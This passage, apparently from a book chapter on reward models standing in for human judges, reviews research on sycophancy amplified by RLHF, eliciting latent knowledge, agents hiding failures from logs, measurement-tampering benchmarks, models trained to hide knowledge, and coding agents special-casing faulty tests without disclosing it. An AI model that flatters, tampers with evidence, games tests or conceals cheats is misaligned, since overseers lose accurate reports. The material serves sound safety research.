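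Training a network to resist such changes doesn't make its judgments human either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four networks trained this way and generated 1,008 images, each of which made two of the networks confidently disagree. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because every choice matched one network in the pair and not the other, but none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the rest. People largely agreed among themselves, with the majority verdict of other participants predicting a person's choice about 86% of the time.

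A fairer figure comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They matched participants 67.3% of the time, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. These networks had all learned from labeled photographs, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their models to the choices of particular people. A judge like these networks can agree with people on nearly every ordinary picture or letter but disagree with them on those that an optimizer finds.

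### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Flattery is the best-studied weakness that reward models might copy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a policy more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Suppose the job seeker wrongly believes that employers want four-page letters, and the assistant could either agree or correct the mistake. The *mean gap* is the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones, with each answer weighted by how often the policy would give it before training. Light optimization makes agreement more common if the gap is positive and correction more common if it is negative.

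The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the people who compared them. If a Bradley–Terry reward model fits those people's preferences exactly, it scores agreeing answers higher on average whenever the mean log-odds of people preferring the agreeing answer, taken across all such pairs, is positive.

People can prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a negative gap. Suppose one correction and ten agreeing answers are all equally likely. People prefer each of the first nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that they prefer it only 1% of the time. In log-odds, the first nine contribute about 0.41 each and the tenth about −4.6, so the average is −0.09 and light optimization favors the correction.

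A small bias can also grow a great deal. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores d points more than every correction. If the policy agreed with a share p of such users before training, the share afterwards is

p × e^(βd) / (p × e^(βd) + 1 − p)

The strength of optimization, β, is one divided by the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose the assistant starts by agreeing 30% of the time, and people prefer agreement by 55 to 45, which makes d about 0.2. The share of answers that agree rises to 34% at β = 1, 54% at β = 5, and 76% at β = 10. The reward model in this example predicts people perfectly. At β = 10, the assistant still tells about three in four job seekers to write four pages, even though someone comparing two of its answers would hardly notice a preference.

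Under strong optimization, average scores no longer determine whether agreement increases, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh everything else. Shapira and colleagues therefore also ran tests in which they added a wrong belief, such as a user's tentative guess at the answer, to factual questions. Publicly available reward models then scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Under best-of-n sampling, agreement rose with n on these questions and fell on the rest. Reward models copy people's liking for true answers as well as their liking for agreement, and the liking for true answers was stronger on most of the questions tested.

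People's own choices show a weaker and less consistent bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences. They graded the answers with a language model that agreed with human graders on about 92% of cases. For each collection, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one. They also separated the results by whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery.

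| Margin for the more agreeable answer, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred answers that agreed with invalid moral claims, while raters in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment showed little or no such preference. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such voters reward agreement more than outsiders would, partly because someone who holds a misconception will mistake an answer that shares it for a correct one. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the collections also differ in who took part and which answers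 they compared.

The two studies are compatible. We would expect a positive gap on a minority of questions if people favor agreement mainly on certain questions, and the formula shows why even a weak preference can do damage there. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise a possibility that counts against the critics' premise. If most claims in a collection are valid, people may reward agreement for good reasons, and the reward model may still learn that agreement in general earns approval. It will then give a high score to agreement with a false claim that the same people would have wanted corrected. This is model-only error, which a more accurate model of those people would remove, so some of the flattery that training produces may come from inaccurate models of people.

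### What drops out when the judge can't change

Even if a model has copied every human weakness, no one can wear down its judgment over time, as they could a live judge's. An assistant gains nothing by spending months cultivating the job seeker's taste for praise.

A warm reply that would win over the uninfluenced job seeker on first reading still gets a high score. The model shares this error because it predicts the verdict the job seeker would give after reading the reply, so its score includes any effect the reply has on them.

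Replacing a human judge with a model prevents more grooming when the model's memory is short. If the model scores one reply at a time, earlier replies can't influence its score. If it plays a user through a 20-turn conversation and judges at the end, the agent can spend the first ten turns gaining its trust. The adversary in the trust game did this to the network, and then to people, within ten rounds. A developer can prevent this by scoring shorter stretches of conversation, but then the judge also misses benefits that take longer to appear.

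The remaining harm isn't trivial. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the endorsing chatbot won higher ratings after only one conversation, and test users liked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues measured different effects, so comparing the studies doesn't show what share of the harm builds up slowly. A fixed judge would help a person who would have become dependent over a year more than someone who asks for advice once and gets a flattering answer.

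A judge whom the agent has never influenced may still be tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label answers under stressful conditions may prefer different answers than they otherwise would. If many of them work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift the same way, and averaging over more labels wouldn't remove the shift. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data on it. If it is correct, an accurate model of these people would reproduce the shift in their preferences.

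### Modeling a better judge than the person

A developer might respond by modeling how the person would judge with more facts, more time or a calmer mind. The best evidence that this can help comes from the dispute over the reading task. When Chandna and colleagues kept their newer language model and other changes and cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it reached 72% with the full passage. The reward model had learned from ordinary chat preferences in both cases, so most of the improvement came from giving the judge and the policy the whole text. This worked because the passage was available and the agent hadn't written it.

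Careful labels seem to help much less when the model can't see the facts behind them. One of the reward models Wen and colleagues used had learned from people who were told to do their best with no time limit. Training against it raised the evaluators' error rate by 15.6 points, compared with 7.4 for the one trained on quick votes by chat users. The two models differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that careful labels make things worse. But a model that can't see the passage can't imitate a careful person's checking, and can learn only what the arguments that person accepted tend to sound like.

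A more reflective person is harder to model than a better-informed one, because nobody can collect the verdicts of someone who has thought everything through. The developer has to describe such a person instead, perhaps in a rubric for an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this can go wrong. From a list of 3,602 values, they picked 20 that sounded desirable but seemed likely to make a judge favor flattery, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small language model against rubrics that emphasized these values or played them down. After 1,000 steps, training with the rubrics that emphasized them had produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than training with the others. The effect was modest, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

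Most people would say that a wiser version of themselves was more empathetic, so a developer could easily write such a rubric in good faith. The mistake would also be hard to find. In the invented example from the previous section, the flattering answer had a quality of 3 but got a score of 7, because people overrated it by 4. A judge modeled on a wiser person should give it 3. By the earlier definition, that judge has a model-only error of −4, which cancels the shared error of 4. Evaluators who compare the judge with ordinary people will find a large disagreement, but they can't tell from it whether the model is wiser or wrong.

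Correcting one known weakness is safer than describing a whole ideal person. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction for flattery, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example of the four-page letters, subtracting 0.2 points would keep the assistant's rate of agreement at 30%, but not lower it, however hard the developer optimized. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and needs a detector for both stated and implied agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against such a detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

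Idealizing the judge therefore reduces the error if someone can check the result, and otherwise only moves the error into the ideal. For the reading questions, groups of three to five people who had read without a time limit supplied the correct answers, and a developer can test a model against those answers. Recruiters and interviews can provide a check on the job seeker's letters. No such check exists for Derek, the aspiring poet who would come to hate the life. If the more reflective Derek knows how that life would turn out, the model has to predict Derek's future as well as his judgment. Without that knowledge, he may still want to be a poet however long he reflects.

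## Judging evidence that the agent produced

The job seeker can read a cover letter and judge it directly. Suppose the assistant now submits the applications too, and the job seeker sees only a log of what it did. If a submission fails and the assistant leaves the failure out of the log, the job seeker will be satisfied. A perfect model of the job seeker, free of any influence from the assistant, will give the same high rating because it reads the same log. The undeserved part of that rating is shared error. Changing the evidence without influencing the judge is called *observation tampering*.

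### The diamond and the screen

The best-known example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery that its owner doesn't know how to operate. One part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given sequence of actions. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

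This design already replaces the live judge with a model of a human. The people rate videos of things that haven't happened, so nothing the system does in the vault can change them. But suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, plays a film of the room with the diamond in place, and then takes the diamond. The predicted video looks perfect, and the human model rates it highly because any person would. A plan that stops the robber therefore scores no higher in the search than one that lets the film play.

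To predict that the camera will show the film, however, the predictor has to account for the screen. It must represent somewhere in its calculations that the camera no longer shows the room. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report such facts. If the raters could ask whether the diamond was still there and get a truthful answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

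An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a part that answers questions and has access to the predictor's internal calculations. Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to know what happened, and hope that it also answered correctly about complicated ones. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out about the room into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the actions. Their answers agree in simple scenes, but when the film is playing, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator that it is on its pedestal.

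The human simulator is a model of a human, and making it more accurate doesn't help. If the people who label the training scenes make a mistake, the simulator reproduces it and scores better than the direct translator, which is penalized for its correct answer. If they never make a mistake, both reporters fit the data equally well, so the data doesn't determine which one training will find.

### More cameras and better-informed people

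Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible for a vault owner to install more cameras and point some at the others, but they don't want to depend on this because a more capable system might fool all the cameras. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the AI guarding it.

The owner could also keep some sensors secret, showing their readings to the people who label scenes but not to the predictor. A human simulator could adapt by predicting what the secret sensors recorded, then working out what a person would conclude from all the readings. This takes little extra calculation if the system can guess which sensors exist, perhaps from the owner's past behavior. The search would then favor plans that fool the secret sensors as well as the visible ones. A developer can make guessing harder by installing the sensors after collecting the training data,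 but this works only until the system finds another way to infer that they exist.

Better-informed labelers run into a similar problem. A person could stage some tampering and then label the scene, knowing what happened even if an observer would miss it. That would rule out a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that draws the best inference any person could. Such a reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that people don't understand. In the report's hypothetical example, a fact about transistors lets harmless-looking actions corrupt the camera's memory. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that human understanding would keep up with the predictor's with comparable resources.

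These arguments show how the remedies could fail but not how often they would. The Alignment Research Center rejects a training strategy once someone can describe a plausible case in which it fails. In the two months after the report, the center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, but describes a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

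One proposal was to penalize a reporter whose answers flip when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. If the robber's screen goes up slowly, the camera catches it, but if it goes up between two frames, the video shows nothing unusual. As the screen gets faster over a series of attempts, the human simulator's answer flips from "gone" to "safe" once the camera misses it, while the direct translator's answer stays the same. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Opposite states of the room could then differ internally by only the word "not", so the direct translator's answers would flip too. The contest didn't test whether real networks store facts this awkwardly.

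### What feedback on answers can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into a theorem, using the causal influence diagrams described earlier. Their running example is an AI weather reporter that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, although it affects the other readings. The theorem relies on three definitions:

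- A variable is *latent* for someone who doesn't observe it directly when making a decision. Sunshine is latent for the developers, so their feedback can't depend on it directly.
- An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses a policy that earns the most reward under every shift in how its environment behaves. If the wind gauge jams and the agent's reward depends on the real wind, it has to stop relying on the gauge.
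- An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it has observed.

An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee trusts a mistaken linesman and makes the wrong call. If an agent is capable enough and observes enough to identify the right answer, its honest answer is the true one. Rewarding true answers might therefore make such an agent honest, but the evaluator who gives the reward can only compare the agent's answer with their own best guess.

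If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will repeat those mistakes, because doing so earns the reward. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, since the evaluator need not be human. Random mistakes may do no harm, because the agent can't anticipate them. By this standard, a human model may be a worse evaluator than the people it copies. It can remove much of the randomness in their verdicts while keeping their systematic errors, which makes those errors easier to learn.

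The main theorem applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. As long as the evaluator is right, an agent that aims to give the true answer acts the same as one that aims to give the evaluator's answer, and both earn the same reward. They differ only in situations outside training where the evaluator would be wrong. A training strategy that selects agents only by their performance in training could produce either one, so it can't guarantee an honest agent. For example, if an engineer correctly labels every program in a training set, the agent could learn either to recognize correct code or to predict the engineer's labels. The difference would appear only with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

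This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may produce the evaluation simulator but gives no probability that it will. It also doesn't apply to a strategy that favors honest agents on a basis other than their answers, such as an inspection of the network's internal activity. The theorem covers only questions about the value of a variable, not about causes. It also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so a predictor that tracked what was at each point in space would first need a way to translate this into "inside the vault".

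Unlike the main theorem, the result about predictable mistakes also requires that the agent's answer not affect anything else its reward depends on. An agent that tampers with the evaluator's camera breaks this condition.

Researchers can also design training to influence which of the two agents emerges. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a language model check users' answers to one-digit additions, and rewarded it for accepting some wrong answers. During training, they told the model how suggestible the evaluator was. Afterwards, they described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. The method failed in three of nine runs. It also relied on an exact description of the evaluator's weakness, which the researchers could give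 because they had designed it, whereas nobody could describe the tricks that the vault's raters would miss.

### Rewarding what the judge can't see

Tampering doesn't require a system as elaborate as the vault's. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed what RLHF does when the people who compare outcomes see less than the agent does. People then reward an outcome according to how good they believe it to be. For any policy,

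apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

and RLHF maximizes the apparent value. Suppose that the policy with the highest apparent value isn't truly the best one. Compared with the best policy, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so it must increase overestimation, reduce underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy gains apparent value by increasing overestimation. They call it *overjustification* when a policy reduces underestimation at the expense of true value, like a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next. Their proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

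In one example, an agent installs software while a person reads the log, and the agent can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the agent may have hidden a failure or may never have tried. A person who is too trusting assumes it never tried, which teaches the agent to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can add a long report that the person would rather not read. A person who is too suspicious suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, which teaches it to add the report.

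The job seeker's ratings show how this works in numbers. Suppose that they value a reported failure at −5, a submission the assistant never attempted at 0, and a hidden failure at −6. When the log is empty, they think there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it made no attempt. They therefore rate the empty log at

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6

After a failed submission, hiding the error earns −0.6 and reporting it earns −5. Reporting earns more only if the job seeker puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. A perfect model of the job seeker gives the same ratings, so the assistant learns to hide errors from it too.

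### When knowing the judge's beliefs helps

A developer who knows what the job seeker believed can read the −0.6 differently, as an average over the things that might have happened. If a is the value of no attempt and b is the value of a hidden failure, then

0.9a + 0.1b = −0.6

If a is 0, b is −6, and a developer who scores the assistant on what really happened will penalize hiding. But the equation has other solutions, such as a = −1 and b = +3, which would reward the assistant for hiding failures. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. A log that plainly records that the assistant made no attempt would remove it here. If the job seeker rates that log at 0, a is 0 and b has to be −6.

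Their experiments used a simulated person whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy in four cases, and accounting for the person's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them. They attribute one of those three to luck, because some ambiguity remained in that case too. They also proved that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the values the developer infers.

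Nobody can write down a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In an early experiment they discuss, people watching a video sometimes rewarded a simulated hand that was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball. A developer who knew about this mistaken belief could reward grasping instead.

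For this to work in general, people's beliefs must vary enough across what they see for the developer to work out the value of each feature, as the second log made possible in the job seeker's case. Lang and Forré show that the developer doesn't need the person's exact features. A larger set works if a linear formula can translate it into the person's own and the beliefs still vary enough. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this. The relevant beliefs also include beliefs about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's preferences depended on what they thought the agent could do.

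An ordinary reward model only has to predict the person's verdict. This repair also requires an account of what the person believed and a reliable record of events that the developer can evaluate using the corrected values. If the agent writes that record, it can still manipulate the evaluation.

### Tests for tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the vault in code. Short Python programs act on a list that starts with a diamond in it, and three measurements then check the list's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". A program might remove the diamond, leave a rock that is just as hard, and rewrite the other two checks so that they always pass. A detector has to distinguish these *fake positives* from cases where the diamond is really there. It can learn from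 simple programs whose measurements are trustworthy, but is not given the correct answers for complicated ones. Three other datasets apply the same idea to stories about an AI facing an audit, edited texts, and functions that pass their tests but may be wrong.

One of the better methods used failed tampering to detect successful tampering. When the three measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a detector on a language model's internal activity in such cases, then used it to look for similar activity in cases where all the measurements agreed. Extra sensors are therefore useful even if a perfect trick could fool them all, because imperfect tricks make the measurements disagree. The method beat simple baselines on the vault, the audit stories and the edited texts. On the stories, it did much worse than a detector trained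 on the correct answers, and no method did well on the functions. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so the tests don't show how a system that had learned to tamper would do it.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that look for unusual internal activity in models deliberately given quirks. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced three families of models trained to keep secrets. Some of its elicitation methods examined the models from outside and others used their internals, and both kinds helped auditors uncover the secrets.

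Such results depend on how strongly the models resist revealing what they know. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to perform badly when they think the overseer doesn't know the answer, to comply otherwise, and to resist elicitation. Their strongest model resisted substantially better than earlier test models without losing the knowledge it was hiding. A method that works on the earlier models may therefore fail on a system that resists this well.

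Tests of ordinary coding agents are more reassuring about current behavior. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models programming tasks with contradictory or altered tests that no correct program could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, each time by adding a special case to satisfy the faulty test. Sonnet and Opus never volunteered this in any of 52 cheats. But when Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents admitted all 55 cheats in the study's main set, and an AI judge that read only the reports caught every one. Users might not have noticed these cheats on their own, although anyone who read the code could have found them.

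Ghosh also scripted six dishonest agents to find out which evidence would expose them, using simple keyword rules as the judge. When the judge read the agent's report, test logs and code changes, it missed four of the six. With a transcript that the agent could edit, it missed only the agent that had rewritten the transcript. With a copy that the agent couldn't reach, it caught all six. In 40 further runs, Sonnet could edit its own transcript but never opened the file. The scripted agents show that tampering could hide dishonesty from the judge, and the 40 runs suggest that this model rarely tampers on these tasks.

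### Giving a model more to see than a person could take in

Human judges were vulnerable to doctored evidence before models replaced them. People misjudged the robot hand in an ordinary video. As with flattery, replacing the human judge may expose this weakness but doesn't create it, because doctoring the log may become the agent's best remaining way to earn an undeserved score.

Replacing the human judge with a model also removes a protection, because a human can later discover that the log was false. The job seeker may phone an employer the next week, learn that the application never arrived, and rate the assistant accordingly. A model that scores the log the same evening has no access to that evidence. A developer could delay the score and give the model later evidence, but this slows training and gives the agent more time to doctor that evidence too.

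A model can examine far more evidence than a person, including every command an agent issued and thousands of lines of logs. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams laser measurements to its operator, who can see the numbers but can't interpret them. A model could learn to interpret them. Fuller evidence also helped in the reading experiments, but the developer has to choose it carefully. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) notes that a reward model that scores only the current observation can't distinguish histories that look alike at that moment, so it needs the history as well.

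More evidence doesn't help a model that has learned only to predict the verdicts of people who never looked at that evidence. If job seekers approve of empty logs, a model with access to the complete network traffic will still predict approval. The developer needs some verdicts from people who investigated thoroughly, perhaps by phoning the employers behind one application in a hundred. The problem of the two reporters returns when the model must extend those verdicts to the other 99, because it may learn to recognize applications that arrived, or only those that an investigator would believe had arrived. The difference matters only where the agent could fool an investigator, so thorough checks still leave the agent fewer ways to cheat.

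The simplest improvement is to give the judge evidence from a source that the agent can't tamper with, which a person can use as well as a model can. For example, an employer's website, which the assistant doesn't control, could send its confirmation straight to the judge. The vault's owner has no such source, because the system that guards the diamond can tamper with every sensor in the building.

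## How optimization finds a model's own errors

In the invented example of four answers, the odd text that the imperfect model overrated does harm only if the agent produces it. Suppose the agent writes such a text once in every 10,000 answers. A developer who draws ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will end up with the odd text about once in 1,000 tries. If the developer draws 10,000 answers instead, this will happen 63% of the time. The model has the same error in both cases, but the wider search is far more likely to find it.

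The critics' third premise is that optimization finds such outputs. It can do so by selecting outputs that the model overrates through random error, or by moving to outputs unlike any the model learned from. Random errors usually make the result worse than the model predicted, while unfamiliar outputs can make it worse than no search.

### Lucky overestimates

Suppose three letters are equally good, and a model scores each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the three scores will be too high by 0.85 points on average, because it goes to the letter with the most favorable error. Picking the top score creates this bias even though the model is unbiased on each letter. With 30 letters, the overestimate grows to about two points, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

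This effect, the *optimizer's curse*, need not hurt anyone. The three letters were equally good, so the job seeker loses nothing by sending the luckiest one. As *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains, the curse lies in expecting too much from a decision, and the decision itself may be fine. When letters do differ in quality, picking the top score still helps, though by less than the score suggests. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

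expected quality = average quality + reliability × (score − average score)

*Reliability*, a term used in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If reliability is one half, answers that score four points above the mean are, on average, two points above it in quality. Searching harder for high-scoring answers then raises quality half as much as it raises the score.

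Random errors lead to worse choices when they are larger for some options than for others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by large random amounts, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who trusts all the labels equally picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50. The remedy is to move each unreliable estimate toward the number of coins such boxes usually hold, which requires knowing how unreliable the estimate is. An ordinary reward model returns a score without any measure of its reliability.

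A person who overrates a letter by chance may not do so the next day, but a fixed model repeats the error every time it sees that letter. During training, a policy can therefore learn to write the letters that the model overrates.

The size of the rarest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), named after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), compares errors with *light tails*, where extreme values are vanishingly rare, and errors with *heavy tails*, where they are only uncommon. If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality keeps rising as the developer relaxes the KL penalty. If the errors have heavy tails, a policy can reach any score while its answers remain no better on average than before training. An extremely high score then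 almost always comes from one enormous error. The KL penalty gives little protection, because a policy that produces a hugely overrated answer once in 1,000 times has barely moved from the reference. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, the highest scores go along with lower quality.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two public reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring about the two models, but Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on quality, so their favorable theorem may not apply.

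### Leaving the data behind

A reward model trained on answers of up to 300 words can learn that people prefer longer ones and then overrate a 3,000-word reply. This error is systematic rather than random, because the model has extended a true pattern past the point where it holds. The model could still rank every pair of the shorter answers correctly, including pairs that the developer kept back to test it.

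*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between lucky overestimates and this kind of failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It suggests Bayes' rule as a remedy for lucky overestimates, but warns that failures of extrapolation are harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply as a system scales up. A developer who has seen only the shorter answers has no obvious reason to mark down longer ones. Optimization makes such cases more common because, as Wang and colleagues describe, it pushes the policy toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

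### The curve that rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much harm these errors do. Checking quality at every stage of optimization would have required many human judgments, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It compared pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

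One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a small proxy picked the best of ten answers, it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it chose a muddled description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Gold scores are erratic on single questions, but their average over many questions rises and then falls smoothly.

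Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score over the starting policy closely follows these formulas, in which log is the natural logarithm:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in quality.

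At the peak of each curve, the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak and the gain there are

d* = α / (2β), R(d*) = α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d* = e^(α/β − 1), R(d*) = β × e^(α/β − 1)

Drawing n answers produces a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert the first pair of results into a number of answers. As an example with invented values, two proxies both have α = 1, but β is 0.2 for the better one and 0.4 for the worse one. The better proxy peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers. The worse one peaks at d = 1.25, or about 12 answers.

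| Answers drawn | Gain with the better proxy | Gain with the worse proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.94 | **0.62** |
| 100 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | **1.25** | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

At 1,400 answers, the worse proxy has lost its entire gain. With more than that, the user would be better off with the first answer the assistant wrote.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before, so the same divergence represents different amounts of optimization under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold-score curves looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

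They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extrapolation. If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Because it did fall, the proxy must also have had errors of another kind.

Better proxies delayed the point at which optimization began to exploit their errors. β fell smoothly as proxy size increased, and larger proxies generally led to better gold scores. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training once on four times as many improved it substantially.

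Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

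### When people judge the results

The gold judge in these experiments was itself a model. It stood in for the uninfluenced person, and the gap between proxy and gold is model-only error. Shared error can't appear because the study defines the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Their riddle happens to illustrate it. The best of 30,000 answers was a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge. Reward models may also have errors in common that no person would make, in which case comparing two of them would understate the damage.

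Experiments with real people have produced a similar curve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an experiment in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts written by humans with a policy's summaries at several levels of optimization. Light optimization led people to prefer the policy's summaries more often, but under heavier optimization they preferred them less often, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

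The same work found one error in the reward model itself. The researchers collected small edits that improved a summary, then tested whether a separate group of people preferred the edited version and whether the reward model scored it higher. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy could therefore gain reward by adding words that people would prefer it left out.

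### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

If answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m random answers exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m), and a policy that stays within a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this simplified theory, provide no information about any others, so the developer can't use the data to find anything better than the best of those answers. The lower of the two limits, from divergence and from data, determines the gain. The developer should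 therefore let K grow in proportion to log M, since a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Collecting more data is therefore an expensive way to allow more optimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the labeling cost by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40%.

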